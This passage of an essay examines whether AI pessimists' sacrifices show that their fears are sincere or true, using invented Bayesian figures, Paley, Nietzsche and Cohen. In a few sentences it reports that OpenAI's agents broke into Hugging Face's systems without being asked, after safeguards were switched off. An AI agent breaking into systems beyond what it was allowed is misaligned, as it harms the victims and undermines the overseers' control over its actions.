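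Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, takes this further. He argues that the AI industry has spent years presenting its leaders as geniuses whose work outsiders can't understand, and that journalists and politicians now let it set the terms of debate. He thinks the best reply to people like Hubinger is to challenge this framing rather than argue over probabilities. His earlier article gives an example. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many reports described a model that had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, which makes the break-in look more like carelessness by the company and less like malice by the model.

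Ball is right that being honest about a fear doesn't make anyone an authority on extinction. But changing the framing doesn't settle how large the danger is. A pessimist could accept everything Mitchell says and reply that careless companies are what he fears. Ball also claims that the industry is responsible for the story, yet he mentions earlier warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. And when he says that the industry's leaders seem to have come to believe their own myth, he moves from describing a framing to suggesting that they believe it because it flatters them, which is a charge of motivated belief.

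### From cost to absence of motive

A sacrifice bears less directly on the charge that AI pessimism is wishful. Suppose an observer has four explanations for why a man says he is pessimistic about AI. The arguments may have convinced him (evidence). The belief may soothe him, as despair does when it releases a person from obligations (comfort). He may want the friendship and respect of other pessimists (belonging). Or he may not believe what he says (insincerity). The observer gives each explanation a 25 percent chance and then learns that the man has made a large sacrifice.

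What the observer should now think depends on how often each kind of person makes such sacrifices. Suppose 10 percent of people convinced by evidence would make a large sacrifice, compared with 1 percent of those who believe for comfort, 10 percent of those who believe in order to belong and 0.5 percent of the insincere. Out of 4,000 professed pessimists, 1,000 of each kind, 215 would then make one, including 100 convinced by evidence. The chance that evidence explains this man's belief is therefore 100 ÷ 215, or about 47 percent. All these inputs are invented, since nobody has measured them. The last two columns of the table show how the result changes with the figure for belonging.

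| Explanation | Chance before the sacrifice | After it, if belonging leads 10 percent to make one | If 20 percent | If 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 25% | 47% | 32% | 74% |
| Comfort | 25% | 5% | 3% | 7% |
| Belonging | 25% | 47% | 63% | 15% |
| Insincerity | 25% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

With the original figures, the sacrifice almost rules out comfort and insincerity as explanations, which is why it impresses people. But evidence and belonging lead to sacrifices equally often, so they are still as likely as each other. The sacrifice therefore doesn't help the costly-belief reply, because the probability that the belief is motivated, whether by comfort or by belonging, has gone from 50 percent to 51.

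The figure for belonging would be higher, perhaps 20 percent, in a group that admires and rewards people who give things up. The sacrifice would then make it more likely that the belief is motivated, with belonging at 63 percent and evidence at 32. But if the act lost a man the respect of the group he wanted to belong to, the figure would be much lower. If it were 2 percent, the probability that his belief came from evidence would rise to 74 percent. So the same loss of money can count for or against a pessimist, depending on what his friends think of it.

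The result also depends on which explanations the observer lists. A person may be so afraid of overlooking a danger that he misreads the evidence, as Mele describes, and he might make sacrifices as readily as someone who read it well. If the observer adds this as a fifth explanation and starts all five at 20 percent, the evidence explanation rises to only 32 percent after the sacrifice, even with belonging back at its original figure. People also hold beliefs for several reasons at once. The observer might do better to ask how much each reason contributed, but the arithmetic would be harder and the inputs would be just as uncertain.

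Critics sometimes apply the test in reverse and treat the lack of a sacrifice as a sign of bad faith. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* complains that nearly all the engineers who predict doom carry on building AI, and wonders whether even Coxon gave up the money he had made. But in the original figures, 3,785 of the 4,000 professed pessimists make no large sacrifice, and 995 of those are insincere, so the lack of a sacrifice raises the chance of insincerity only from 25 to 26 percent. Defector's suspicion would be reasonable if sincere believers nearly always resigned. Goedecke explains that many stay because they think someone will build superintelligence anyway, that whoever builds it first may be able to stop everyone else, and that a safe version could save humanity. These may be bad reasons, or convenient ones for people with well-paid jobs, but a person can sincerely hold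 them.

### Telling evidence from belonging

An observation can help decide between these two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. The most useful observation is that a person held the belief before he knew anyone who shared it. Suppose that evidence convinced 100 of the people who made a sacrifice, and another 100 wanted to belong. Suppose also that 30 of the first group believed before they knew anyone who agreed, but only 3 of the second did, perhaps because they had read about the group and hoped to join it. Evidence then convinced 30 of the 33 early believers, or 91 percent, and 70 of the 167 later ones, or 42 percent. An early belief is therefore strong support for the view that evidence convinced a pessimist. A late belief counts only slightly against that view, because good arguments also reach most people through friends.

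Others should be able to check when the belief began, because people can misreport their own conversions, as early converts to the Unification Church did when their account didn't match what researchers had seen. Yudkowsky left a record that can be checked. The magazine Arc quotes an early text in which he admitted not knowing whether the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, would improve people or break them up for spare atoms. He took the machines' side: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He later decided that superintelligence would kill everyone by default. Arc reports that he then made powerful friends, including the investor Peter Thiel, who helped to fund his institute, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who first took superintelligence seriously after hearing him speak. These rewards came too late to explain why he changed his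 mind, though they may have made it harder for him to return to his earlier view.

Whose respect the pessimist lost also matters. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers of AI, as Ball recounts, and in doing so he contradicted Yann LeCun and other colleagues in the field that had made him famous. A wish to belong to that field would have kept him quiet. A safety researcher in San Francisco doesn't give similar evidence by being mocked on television, because her friends don't mind. Telling those friends that an argument they rely on is wrong would show that she can disagree with them, which is some evidence that she isn't a pessimist merely to please them. But a person can lose standing in one group while trying to gain it in another, so an observer has to know which group the person cared about at the time.

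Willingness to welcome good news is harder to judge, because nearly all pessimists say they would love to be wrong. How they respond to a particular piece of good news is more informative. When a safety method works better than expected, someone who believes because of the evidence should lower his estimate of the risk or explain why the result matters less than it seems. Someone who wants to belong is more likely to praise the result but keep his estimate close to his friends'. But a past sacrifice can also make a person resist good news, so stubbornness shows more about why he keeps the belief than about how he formed it.

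A pessimist who passes all of these tests has a much better case than one who has only suffered, but the results can't simply be added up, because a single trait can explain more than one pass. Someone who enjoys disagreeing with the people around him might become a pessimist early, alone and to the annoyance of his colleagues. He would pass the first two tests for a reason that has nothing to do with evidence. Such people may be rare, but they are probably more common among the first to adopt a strange belief than in the general population.

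### From absence of motive to truth

Even proof that arguments had convinced a man would not show that the arguments were good. The best-known attempt to infer that a belief is true from the suffering of people who held it is William Paley's *A View of the Evidences of Christianity* (1794). Paley, an English clergyman, argued that people "professing to be original witnesses" of Christian miracles had spent their lives in hardship and danger because of what they reported. He thought nobody would do that for a story they had made up.

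Historians dispute how much anyone knows about what those people suffered. But if Paley was right, his argument has some force, because he was writing about witnesses. A man who says he ate breakfast with someone who had recently died must know whether he is inventing it. Once it is clear that he isn't lying, he has fewer ways to be wrong, though he could still be confused. The legal exception for statements against interest is useful for the same reason, since Harris was in a good position to know whether he had been carrying cocaine.

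An insider's sacrifice gives some reason to trust their account of what they have witnessed, but no pessimist has witnessed the end of the world. Coxon knows what his colleagues told him in private, but he can't observe the future. When CNN asked him how AI might cause extinction, he cited the recent hacking by OpenAI's model, and Ball remarks that he too could have told that story. Marks's claim that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried than junior staff, which TechCentral.ie also quotes, looks more like inside knowledge. This difference would be important if seniority gave people access to alarming evidence. But the company's founders were already worried about AI when they started it, so its longest-serving employees might be more worried regardless of what they have seen since.

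Friedrich Nietzsche rejected arguments like Paley's. In section 53 of *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, he denied that a martyr's death shows anything about the truth of his cause. He thought martyrs had done great harm, because people assume there must be some truth in a belief that someone is willing to die for. Henrich's theory would explain why people assume this. Nietzsche also thought persecutors stupid, since they made their victims' cause look honourable. He went too far if he meant that suffering is never evidence, because it can show that a witness isn't lying. But he was right about people who suffer for a doctrine or a forecast. In the sixteenth century, both Catholics and Protestants went to the stake for contradictory doctrines, which can't all have been true.

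The dispute over AI is similar. Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who thinks that both the "doomers" and the "accelerationists" (who want AI developed as fast as possible) sincerely believe their proposals could affect the future of countless people. If he is right, their sincerity can't show which side is correct.

Distress is no better as evidence that a belief is true. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* describes what happened when a member of Yudkowsky's online community suggested that a future AI might torture people who had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and said that the idea had given several members nightmares and nervous breakdowns. Those members must have taken the idea seriously, since people don't have nightmares about ideas they only pretend to believe. But most pessimists, like nearly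 everyone else, don't think the danger is real.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat a belief's discreditable origin as a refutation. In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), the philosopher Roger White considered challenges such as "you just believe that because your parents did." He argued that the cause of a belief doesn't count against it merely by not being a reason for it. Learning the cause should make a person less confident only if it gives them grounds to think they may well be mistaken, and White doubted that many familiar challenges of this kind do so. If a woman discovers that she fears AI because her friends do, she should ask whether her friends are likely to be right. Her belief has a respectable origin if they studied the question carefully, but if they adopted it from one another, she has lost a reason for it and should look at the arguments again.

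The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a related worry. He noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, generally accepted a certain philosophical distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard generally rejected it. He suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. A safety researcher may similarly suspect that she would be an optimist if a different laboratory had hired her first. Her reason to be less certain is that equally able people have heard the same arguments and disagree, but the optimist in the other laboratory has the same reason.

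Either discovery about motive would settle little, as a last example shows. Suppose an observer has studied the technical arguments and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent. He then learns that many well-informed people are afraid, which he thinks is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. His estimate rises to about 17 percent. If someone then proves that these people would have been just as afraid whether or not the danger was real, he should return to 5 percent and go no lower, because that is where the technical arguments left him. If someone proves instead that they had no motive for believing in the danger, he may go somewhat above 17 percent, to the extent that he had been allowing for one, though they could still share a mistaken assumption. An observer who began at 50 percent would move to 80 and back to 50. These figures are invented too, but whatever numbers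 one chooses, most of the disagreement between the two observers comes from how they judge the technical arguments.

Some critics do turn to those arguments. A TechCentral.ie columnist, in *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt because "people having extreme worries is not a sign of being wrong". He then argues that current AI systems have no minds, so they can't decide anything, including to wipe out humanity. A pessimist can answer that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone asking them to, and that whether they had minds would have made little difference to the victim.

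In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He was angry about how Pinker, a psychologist, had written about pessimists, but he answered Pinker's arguments before complaining about his conduct. Pinker had argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than the last in any ordinary sense of the word, and that at some point they will overtake people. Either man could be right about AI even if he had personal reasons for his view, such as a dislike of pessimists or a wish to please his friends.
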